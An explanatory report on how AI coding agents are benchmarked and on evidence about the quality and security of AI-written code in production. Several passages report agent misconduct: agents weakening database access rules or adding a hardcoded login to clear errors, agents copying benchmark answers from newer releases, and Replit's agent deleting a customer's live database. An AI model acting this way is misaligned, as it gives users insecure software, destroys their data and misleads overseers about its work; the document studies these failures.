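GPT-6 Astra's percentages in the first row correspond to 32, 62 and 136 checkpoints. At 74 checkpoints (136 − 62), the main behaviour worked but an error case or an unusual input did not. These failures account for the largest loss and mostly involve requirements that the agent had to infer. At another 30 (62 − 32), everything new worked but something from an earlier checkpoint failed. The latest change did not necessarily cause the failure, because if the agent misses an unusual case at the first checkpoint and never repairs it, the same test fails at every later one.

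Runs of complete success are therefore short. GPT-5.5 met the strict standard at least once in 18 of the 36 problems, but at only 29 checkpoints in total, an average of 1.6 for each of those 18. None of the 15 models in the paper, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed a whole problem.

Surprisingly, GPT-6 Astra met the strict standard at only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5, while scores on many other coding benchmarks rose quickly. Agents may have improved little at this kind of work, or some tests may require details that the specification doesn't settle, as many SWE-bench tests did. Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but the search tool's specification shows the order in which to list several matches only in an example and never states it as a rule. Differences of two or three checkpoints are also too small to show which of the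 leading models is best.

Averaged over the paper's models, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times. The agents' own earlier code may not explain the whole fall, because later checkpoints may also be harder. Separating the two causes would require also starting agents on the later checkpoints from clean code. Orlanski and colleagues cite a similar decline on another benchmark, EvoClaw, which chains an agent's code across 98 milestones. Pass rates on it fell from 80% to 38%.

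### Whether the code decays

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions plus one. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

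Suppose the shop's `refund` function has a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, which gives a mass of 16 × 10 = 160. Eight smaller functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, have a combined mass of 8 × 20 = 160. Erosion is 160/320, or 50%. If the agent adds gift cards by inserting eight more decisions and 44 lines into `refund`, that function's mass becomes 24 × 12 = 288, and erosion rises to 64%. If it writes a separate gift-card function with a complexity of 8 and 36 lines, erosion falls to 43%.

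Verbosity is the share of lines that either match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other code. (The leaderboard's version needs some caution. It lists 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's lines as matching a pattern but gives 15.8% for matches and duplicates together, so at least one column must measure something other than its description.)

Over the course of a problem, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a single function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of the function's seven command-line options instead of one piece of code for all seven.

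Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The averages differ greatly, and the gap hardly depends on how popular the human project is. The rates of change are harder to compare because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a program with at most eight features, while a human project's step runs from one sampled change to the next, often in a mature program that a single change can barely affect.

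Instructions can make the code cleaner. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The code started out cleaner, but it usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

Cleaner code did not work better, either. With that prompt, GPT-5.5's strict rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the average across the three models tested fell by 2.4 points. Similarly, on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 produced much less erosion at extra-high effort than at medium effort, but it cost four times as much and got slightly fewer checkpoints correct. So erosion is probably not the main reason agents fail within eight checkpoints. It may matter more after fifty checkpoints, or when a person has to take over the code, but *SlopCodeBench* does not test either case.

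### Changes a maintainer would accept

Senior SWE-Bench and FrontierCode test single changes to large existing projects and include code quality in the score. The companies behind these benchmarks also run the leaderboards. Snorkel AI, which runs Senior SWE-Bench, sells data for training and testing models, and Cognition, which runs FrontierCode, sells the coding agent Devin.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks, half of them private, from 12 open-source repositories. The requests describe the desired result and leave the method to the agent. Good solutions may therefore have different parts with different names, which makes fixed tests difficult. Instead, a second agent follows instructions from experts to write tests that fit each submitted solution. A separate LLM judge then compares the code with the rest of the project and a reference solution. According to Snorkel AI, which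 developed the benchmark with researchers from Princeton and Wisconsin, the judge's criteria include whether the change is as small as possible and whether the general approach is sound.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Basic solves that were also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% | 60% |

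In July, only 28% of GPT-5.5's solves still counted when design was also scored. GPT-6 Astra has since almost caught up with Anthropic's models on quality. The basic solve rate, which ignores design, has hardly changed from the 62.1% that Snorkel AI (2026) reported for Claude Opus 5 at the end of July. The two sets of results may cover slightly different tasks, because Snorkel AI has removed five from the score. According to its *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, it removed them because agents kept copying the fix from newer published releases of the same package.

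FrontierCode asks whether a maintainer would merge the change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The grader checks six things:

- whether the change solves the problem
- whether it breaks anything else
- whether it passes the project's automatic build and style checks
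- whether the agent's own tests detect the original fault
- whether it leaves unrelated code alone
- whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions

In the fourth check, the grader runs the agent's tests on the old code. They must fail there, because a test that passes both before and after the fix doesn't test the fix.

The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would not merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that meets them all gets a weighted score for everything it did well. The share of solutions that meet every blocker is therefore at least as high as the average score.

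A change can work today and still cause trouble later. In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and the rest directly to the screen, as before. The output was correct, but if a programmer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

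Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks than version 1.1. The average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger. It also has 43% more blockers. Some criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. For the shop's agent, this would mean finding `reverse_charge`.

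| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The two leading models lost 9 to 11 points, and the others on Cognition's list lost 19 to 27. The choice of model seemed to matter much less on the easier version. The tasks, changes and standards all grew at once, so the drop doesn't show how much each contributed.

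The standard is also higher than the one human contributors met. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle mistakes in the merged version. One merged change contained a security vulnerability. Cognition said in June that it did not plan to publish the tasks, which keeps the answers out of training data but also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. A model can still find the answer online during a run, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition gives zero to runs it flags for unfair use of the internet.

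### Rebuilding a whole program

When an agent has to rebuild an existing program, tests can use the original's output as the correct answer. Cognition quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the agent has to replace part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with a version at least 5,000 times as fast. Hidden tests run both versions and compare their answers, including for cases such as self-loops and empty networks. The task is technically hard, but the request specifies which behaviour to copy and what to leave out.

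The strongest agents are good at building whole programs when they get this kind of information. GPT-6 Astra completed most of the *Zero2Repo* tasks. In Xu and Yu's experiment, agents had to discover a website's behaviour by using it, and the best system fully reproduced less than a quarter of the hidden requirements. The two studies used different models, programs and tests, but the amount of information the agents received is a plausible reason for much of the gap.

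In rebuilding tasks, the agent also chooses a structure only once and is never asked to change the program afterwards, so the program can pass every test and still be hard to extend. LibraryDesignBench comes closer to testing for this problem, because other agents have to use the libraries that an agent designs. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate at 48.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 47.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 45.1%.

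### Tasks that would take a person 27 hours

METR measures how long a task AI agents can handle. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

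This doesn't mean that an agent works for 27 hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that they reliably finish shorter tasks. The usual curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table uses a horizon of 27 hours and two values of *b* chosen only for illustration.

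| Required chance of success | Longest task if b = 1 | Longest task if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.75 hours | 13.5 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours |

Two curves with the same 50% horizon have 99% horizons that differ tenfold. METR publishes 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate.

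A 50% success rate can be useful to a programmer who can recognize the failures and discard them. An owner who puts every result online needs a rate closer to 99%, especially for changes that handle money. Trying again doesn't always help. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

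Senior SWE-Bench has a measure closer to what the owner needs: pass^3, the share of tasks an agent solves in all three of its attempts. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, pass^3 would be 12.5%, while pass@3, which requires at least one success in three attempts, would be 87.5%.

A long time horizon is also weak evidence that a model can work well in a large codebase. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR compares the people whose completion times set the task lengths to new hires or freelancers. Someone who has maintained a project for years might finish a 27-hour task much faster, because a newcomer spends many of those hours learning how the project works. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. Similarly, a year of small requests for the crockery shop is a long series of short tasks, and the time horizon doesn't measure how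 each one affects the next.

The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

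The same proportional increase in the time a task takes a human doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

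Companies' own data suggest much shorter horizons for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because Naam derived the METR-style horizons from a general index of model ability and the companies may define a task differently. The direction of the gap is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

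The November update also included tasks that are hard to score automatically. Models are improving on these too, according to Kinniment and colleagues, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models failed to design useful AI evaluations for METR and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Other work is hard to score because success takes a long time to confirm. For example, a poor structure for the shop's refund code may cause no trouble until the owner asks for gift cards a year later.

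## What has happened in production

Some faults take months to appear, so researchers can find them only in software that people have used for that long. Companies mostly keep their code and incident records private, and public projects often don't show which lines an agent wrote. The best evidence covers large numbers of code changes. There is less evidence on vulnerabilities traced to an AI tool, and the evidence on outages is mostly opinion.

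### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

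AI may not explain the whole doubling in output. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after first using Cursor or Claude Code, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By this estimate, adopting the tools multiplied output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

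Quality held up on the available measures. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. But He and colleagues did not match each revert to the change it undid, so the figure doesn't show how often AI-written changes had to be undone.

The number of reverts can also rise while the share of pull requests reverted falls. At the usage levels of April 2026, AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer. A team that previously had 20 reverts in 1,000 pull requests would now have 28 in 1,800. Its revert rate would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, but it would have 40% more failed changes to deal with.

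A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault and choose to undo the change rather than repair it. If the crockery shop's checkout starts charging a few customers twice, the owner may take weeks to find out. By then, newer features depend on the new checkout code, so a programmer repairs it, which counts as a bug fix. A missing permission check may lead to neither a revert nor a fix, because nobody has found it yet.

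Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, a faster increase than for other work. That could mean that AI-written code has more bugs, or that AI has made old ones easier to fix. He et al. had no access to the company's bug reports, so they looked at what developers did next. In the seven days after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after an unlabelled change, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers were busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repairs. The check covered at most 14 days and only the author's own fixes, so it misses faults that surfaced later or that a colleague repaired.

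The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They are weaker evidence about old code, where the gain in output was small and statistically uncertain. The company also had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, and automated reviewers took over much of the checking from people during the study.

### Warnings and flaws in public projects

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 commits carrying the signature of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, and attributed a new warning to the commit only if it was on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the warning was still in the project's latest version.

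About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one warning, for a total of 484,366 warnings. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The affected commits averaged 17.5 warnings each, and one missing definition can trigger a warning on every line that uses it, so the number of commits is a better guide than the number of warnings. Possible errors in program behavior appeared in 0.5% of all commits, and possible security problems in 1.7%.

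The agents removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed. This doesn't show the agents were worse than people, because a growing program usually gains warnings whoever writes it. Two researchers checked a sample of the warnings by hand and judged about 14% to be false alarms.

By the end of the study, 22.7% of the warnings were still in the code. The share was almost the same for warnings more than nine months old (22.8%) and less than three months old (21.3%). Developers therefore seem to remove most problems early or leave them in place, although the older and newer warnings may be of different kinds.

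By contrast, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that AI commits were followed by human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. The paper attributes this to people giving agents a lot of bug fixing and maintenance work. The measure excludes fixes made by agents, so the result is weak evidence that AI-written code has fewer bugs.

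Deng and colleagues audited 200 complete, live web applications written by AI and found that 91% had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical in severity. Larger applications had more flaws in total but fewer per line of code. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information and had a flaw that would have let an attacker take full control of its back end.

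Deng and colleagues tested whether a newer agent would make the same mistakes. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and requested the same feature again. GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the flaw in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%). The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did no better, at 26.2%. Telling Terra that the code should be ready for production lowered its rate to 11.0%, while a detailed technical prompt raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally. The researchers checked only for the original flaw and closely similar ones, so code that passed may have had other flaws.

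### Comparing with human-written code

None of these results shows whether people would have done better on the same work. Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison because a commit without an AI signature may still contain AI-written code. *Agent or Human?* (2026) points out that people also revise agents' code after merging it.

Mislabeling AI and human changes usually makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose 12% of AI changes and 8% of human changes later need a repair. If AI wrote a quarter of the changes counted as human, the measured human rate would be 9%, and the measured difference would shrink from four percentage points to three.

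One solution is to use older code as the human baseline. *Agent or Human?* compares signed agent commits with human commits from the same repositories in three periods, the first of which predates LLM assistants. But the projects were younger in that first period and may have had different developers and easier tasks. He and colleagues' comparison of developers with their own earlier work has a similar weakness, because the company's review process also changed.

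Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by running an experiment in which they decide who uses AI. One such experiment, cited by He and colleagues, found no maintainability penalty when developers later changed code that others had written with AI. It did not test how often such code fails in use.

Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of their applications, but they warn against comparing this directly with the 3.74% incidence that OWASP gives. They put every application through four AI audits, and human-written applications would probably also look worse under that much scrutiny.

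The table compares the designs. It includes an earlier study of Cursor, also led by He, which found a temporary increase in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity.

| Source | Code studied | Compared with | Measure of quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One company's pull requests | The same developers before using AI | Reverts and follow-up fixes | No clear decline |
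| Earlier Cursor study | 807 GitHub repositories | The same projects before adoption | Complexity | Lasting increase |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 AI-signed commits | The code just before each commit | Static analysis | 9.1% added a warning |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Public AI commits | Chance | Later human bug fixes | Fewer than expected |
| Deng and colleagues | 200 live applications | Nothing | Confirmed exploitable flaws | 91% had at least one |

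These results are compatible. A change can raise complexity or open a security hole without anyone reverting it, and a professional team with reviewers works very differently from a person who publishes an application whose code nobody has read.

### Tracing vulnerabilities to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* works backwards from publicly reported vulnerabilities. For each one, Vibe Security Radar goes through these steps:

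1. It collects the public report and looks for the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. It takes the lines that the fix changed and searches the project's history for the commits that had introduced them.
3. It checks those commits for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. An LLM reads the fix to work out what was wrong, then judges whether each signed commit caused it.

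The last step is necessary because a commit may have changed the faulty file without causing the fault. Tracing is harder when the fix only adds a missing check, such as whether the user owns an order, because there is no faulty line to look up.

In its latest count, which covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, the tracker scanned 46,831 reports and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them high or critical in severity. Not all have a CVE number, because the tracker also includes reports from GitHub's own database. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, published in April, gives a total of 74, with about 18 in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March.

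Dividing 78 by 46,831 (0.17%) does not give the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused, because only 24% of the reports had a fix that the tracker could use and many AI-written commits have no signature. The method also excludes closed-source software, so it would not count a flaw in the crockery shop's private code.

Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, estimates that the real number is five to ten times as high. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao cites OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people control through chat services. It has more than 300 security reports and appears to be largely AI-written, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI were gone. OpenClaw is an unusual project, so applying a multiplier based on projects like it to the whole count gives only a rough guess.

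Some of the 78 cases may also be wrong. A signature shows that a tool took part in a commit, but the tool may not have written the faulty line. The history search can pick the wrong commit, and the LLM can misidentify the cause. Georgia Tech SSLab puts the precision of an early screening step at about 80%, so about one in five of the cases it keeps should have been excluded. A deeper investigation follows and should remove some of them. Wrongly included cases are probably fewer than missed ones, but they make the exact total unreliable.

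The rise from 6 cases to 35 is a poor measure of whether AI-written code is getting worse, because more people were using agents and researchers were using AI to find more bugs in all kinds of software. CyberScoop links this use of AI to Microsoft's security updates, which fixed a record 206 vulnerabilities in June 2026 and then 622 in July. A single project can also make up much of the tracker's count, as in the March snapshot, where half of the ten most recent entries concern OpenClaw. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Zhao says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

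### Row-level rules and the Lovable sites

In the crockery shop, the browser requests an order from the back end, which checks who owns it. In some applications, the browser instead queries the database directly through an API, using a key that every visitor's browser receives. With no back-end code to check who owns an order, the database itself has to restrict which rows each person can see.

Row-level security does this. In PostgreSQL with Supabase's login system, a rule for the shop could look like this:

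```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
FOR SELECT USING (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

The first command turns the protection on. The second allows a user to read a row only if its customer number matches the logged-in user. The database applies the condition to every query, even one that asks for the whole table:

| Rule on the orders table | A stranger who asks for all orders gets | A customer who asks for all orders gets |
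|---|---|---|
| Protection off | Every order | Every order |
| Protection on, no policy | Nothing | Nothing |
| Protection on, with `USING (true)` | Every order | Every order |
| Protection on, with the policy above | Nothing | Only their own orders |

(The table assumes that the API's users have general permission to read the orders table.)

The shop can still look correct with the protection off, because the page may request only the current customer's orders. The `true` rule is easy to miss for the same reason, and checking only that the protection is on won't reveal the problem.

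An agent may also weaken a rule to make an error disappear. If it turns on row-level security without adding a policy, the order page comes up empty. A policy of `USING (true)` fixes that at once, but it does so by allowing access to every row. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 flaws in their study to repairs that had weakened or bypassed a security control. In one application, the agent responded to an error in Supabase's login system by adding a second login route with a fixed username and password in the code.

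Reading and changing data need separate rules. Even a correct rule for changes can allow too much, because it applies to whole rows. A rule that lets customers edit their own orders to correct the address may also let them change the price, unless the shop restricts which columns they can edit.

Databases behind sites built with Lovable had insufficient access rules. The public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-48757, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Deng and colleagues say the flaw lets attackers reach arbitrary user data without logging in. The score is based on what an attacker could do and doesn't show how many people lost data.

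### Faulty code and harmful actions

The faulty configuration on the Lovable sites stayed in place after the agent had finished. Liu and colleagues traced a simpler case in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages. While undoing an accidental change to the program's `cache` setting, Devin wrote code that passed an undefined variable, `cache`, to another function. Python raises an error for this only when the line runs, so the program could start normally and then fail whenever someone used the feature. The maintainer fixed the bug after 42 days.

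One test of that feature would have caught the error. A count of reverts would have missed the maintainer's repair, and might have counted Devin's faulty commit as a revert because its title contains the word "revert". The 14-day window that He and colleagues used would also have been too short.

In Microsoft's Data Formulator, Copilot wrote back-end code that put a table name from a request directly into a database command, which made SQL injection possible. The flaw stayed in the project for several weeks, until the maintainer restructured the code. Liu and colleagues, who report the flaw, do not describe any actual attack that used it.

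One of the OpenClaw flaws on Georgia Tech's list, CVE-2026-31998, involved a setting that should restrict messages to approved users. If the owner turned it on but left the list of approved users empty, the program accepted messages from people it should have blocked. A test with one approved user and one stranger would pass, because the fault appears only when there are no approved users.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a customer's live database while working. The harm came from that action, not from code the agent had written and released, so even perfect application code would not have prevented it. The customer needed an agent without permission to delete live data, and a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

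The distinction affects what the statistics cover. Vibe Security Radar counts vulnerabilities in published code, and Liu and colleagues count warnings in commits, so neither would record a deleted database. The two kinds of failure can overlap, for example when an agent writes a faulty migration and then runs it on the live database.

### What engineering leaders report

Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. In a widely quoted result, 81% said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The leaders also said their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% said release cycles were no faster than before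 AI.

These are opinions, and Undo benefits if companies worry about debugging. The survey covered companies with complex, mission-critical software, where AI-written code may cause more trouble than elsewhere. "Incident" is broader than "outage", and a leader may link an incident to AI without anyone having traced the cause.

Even if every answer was accurate, the 81% would not show that AI-written code is riskier. Suppose AI writes 30% of a company's changes, and each is as likely to cause an incident as a human-written change. If the company has five independent incidents in six months, the chance that an AI-written change caused at least one of them is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Testing whether AI raises the risk would have required data on the total number of incidents and the share of changes that AI wrote.

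## Checks before release

No single check catches both a crash like Firecrawl's and a database that lets anyone read every order. Several checks can detect a broken rule only if someone has stated it.

### Human review

A reviewer reads the change and usually a short description of its purpose. Reviewers can in principle catch any kind of fault this way, including one that only somebody who knows the business would recognise, but they miss many.

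In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks with security risks. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant based on OpenAI's early Codex model. They wrote less secure code than the other 14 on four of the five tasks. On one task, 36% of them wrote a database command open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. On a task about restricting access to one folder, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. The groups were small, and the assistant's effect across all five tasks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Today's agents are also far better than that assistant, so the experiment is now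 mainly useful as a warning about misplaced trust.

Newer evidence suggests that people still overlook risks nobody has mentioned. In the 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants found such a problem. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's ID from the request, so anyone could edit somebody else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were more security concerns. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with vulnerable code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that reviewers of agents' pull requests check whether the code works but not whether it duplicates something already in the project, which agents' code does more often than people's.

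Reviewers also have more to read. At the company that set out to double its output, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Most of the extra changes probably got only a quick look from a person, because the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may still have followed a close reading.

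*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked how their reviewing had changed who answered, 71% said they now paid more attention to design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This is a good use of reviewers' time if something else catches the small mistakes, because only people know what the code is meant to do, such as who should be allowed to cancel an order. Developers who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier than other developers to keep up with the volume, though this comparison could hide a benefit if the busiest developers used AI most. The measures developers found most helpful included moving work back to the code's author, for example by adding a review step before a colleague sees the change. Some authors do little of that work. In *Who Pays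 the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9% of the surveyed reviewers called low-effort AI-written pull requests from newcomers a major problem.

### Review by a second model

Models are good at reviewing short programs that come with a full description. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave 1,036 such programs to six small current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. They wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain the fault and propose a fix. Farrag rechecked these rejections and found that many were right, because the "correct" programs had real defects. This lowered the false-alarm rates to 3.7% and 5.9%.

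A 5.9% false-positive rate is a bigger problem when bugs are rare. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, the reviewer flags nearly all 10, along with about five correct ones. If only one in 100 is buggy, it flags that one and about six correct ones, so most of its warnings are false. Applying every suggestion automatically would also do harm, because although 93.1% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the tests, 28.9% of the changes to correct programs broke them.

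Real changes to large projects are harder to review. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot often missed serious flaws such as SQL injection and commented mainly on minor matters such as style and typos. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A model received the change and the whole project without any hint of the flaw, and got credit only if it explained the cause.

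| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

The first four models are too close to rank. Progress has been quick. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. But 23 flaws were missed by all eight models. On average, the models found nearly three-quarters of memory errors but only about half of logic errors. They also did worse when a flaw's cause was spread over several files.

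In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left the program using memory after releasing it. All eight models reported a problem in that file, but several described a different fault, such as memory that the program never released. The experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because a report that missed the known flaw may have described another real one.

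Tools built for security reviews can raise or lower the share of flaws a model finds. OpenAI's Codex Security had a detection rate 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model in ordinary Codex, mostly because it more often reported no flaws at all. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 points, but cost about ten times as much.

If an automated reviewer blocks a change for the wrong reason, the programmer may fix the wrong thing. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that let users reach another project's data by supplying its identifier. An automated reviewer blocked the change, but only because of an unrelated problem with how a page displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left the data exposed. Of 14 changes that lacked a necessary check, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked nine but identified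 the missing check in only three.

Missing checks are hard to find because there is no faulty line to point at. In the crockery shop, the reviewer would have to notice that the code for viewing an order compares the customer with the owner and the code for cancelling one does not. PRGuard, a reviewer that Chen and colleagues built to search for such comparisons, also blocked nine of the 14 changes and identified nine of the flaws. With two different models, it wrongly blocked four and five of 50 harmless changes. (The comparison with CodeRabbit favours PRGuard somewhat, because an earlier run of it had discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities in the full test.)

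The reviewer can even be the model that wrote the code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 70 of 89 vulnerabilities in their own programs when asked to look for security problems. Every program was vulnerable, so the test did not measure false alarms. A different model may still be a better reviewer, since the models in LSCBench often failed on different tasks.

### Tests written by the same agent

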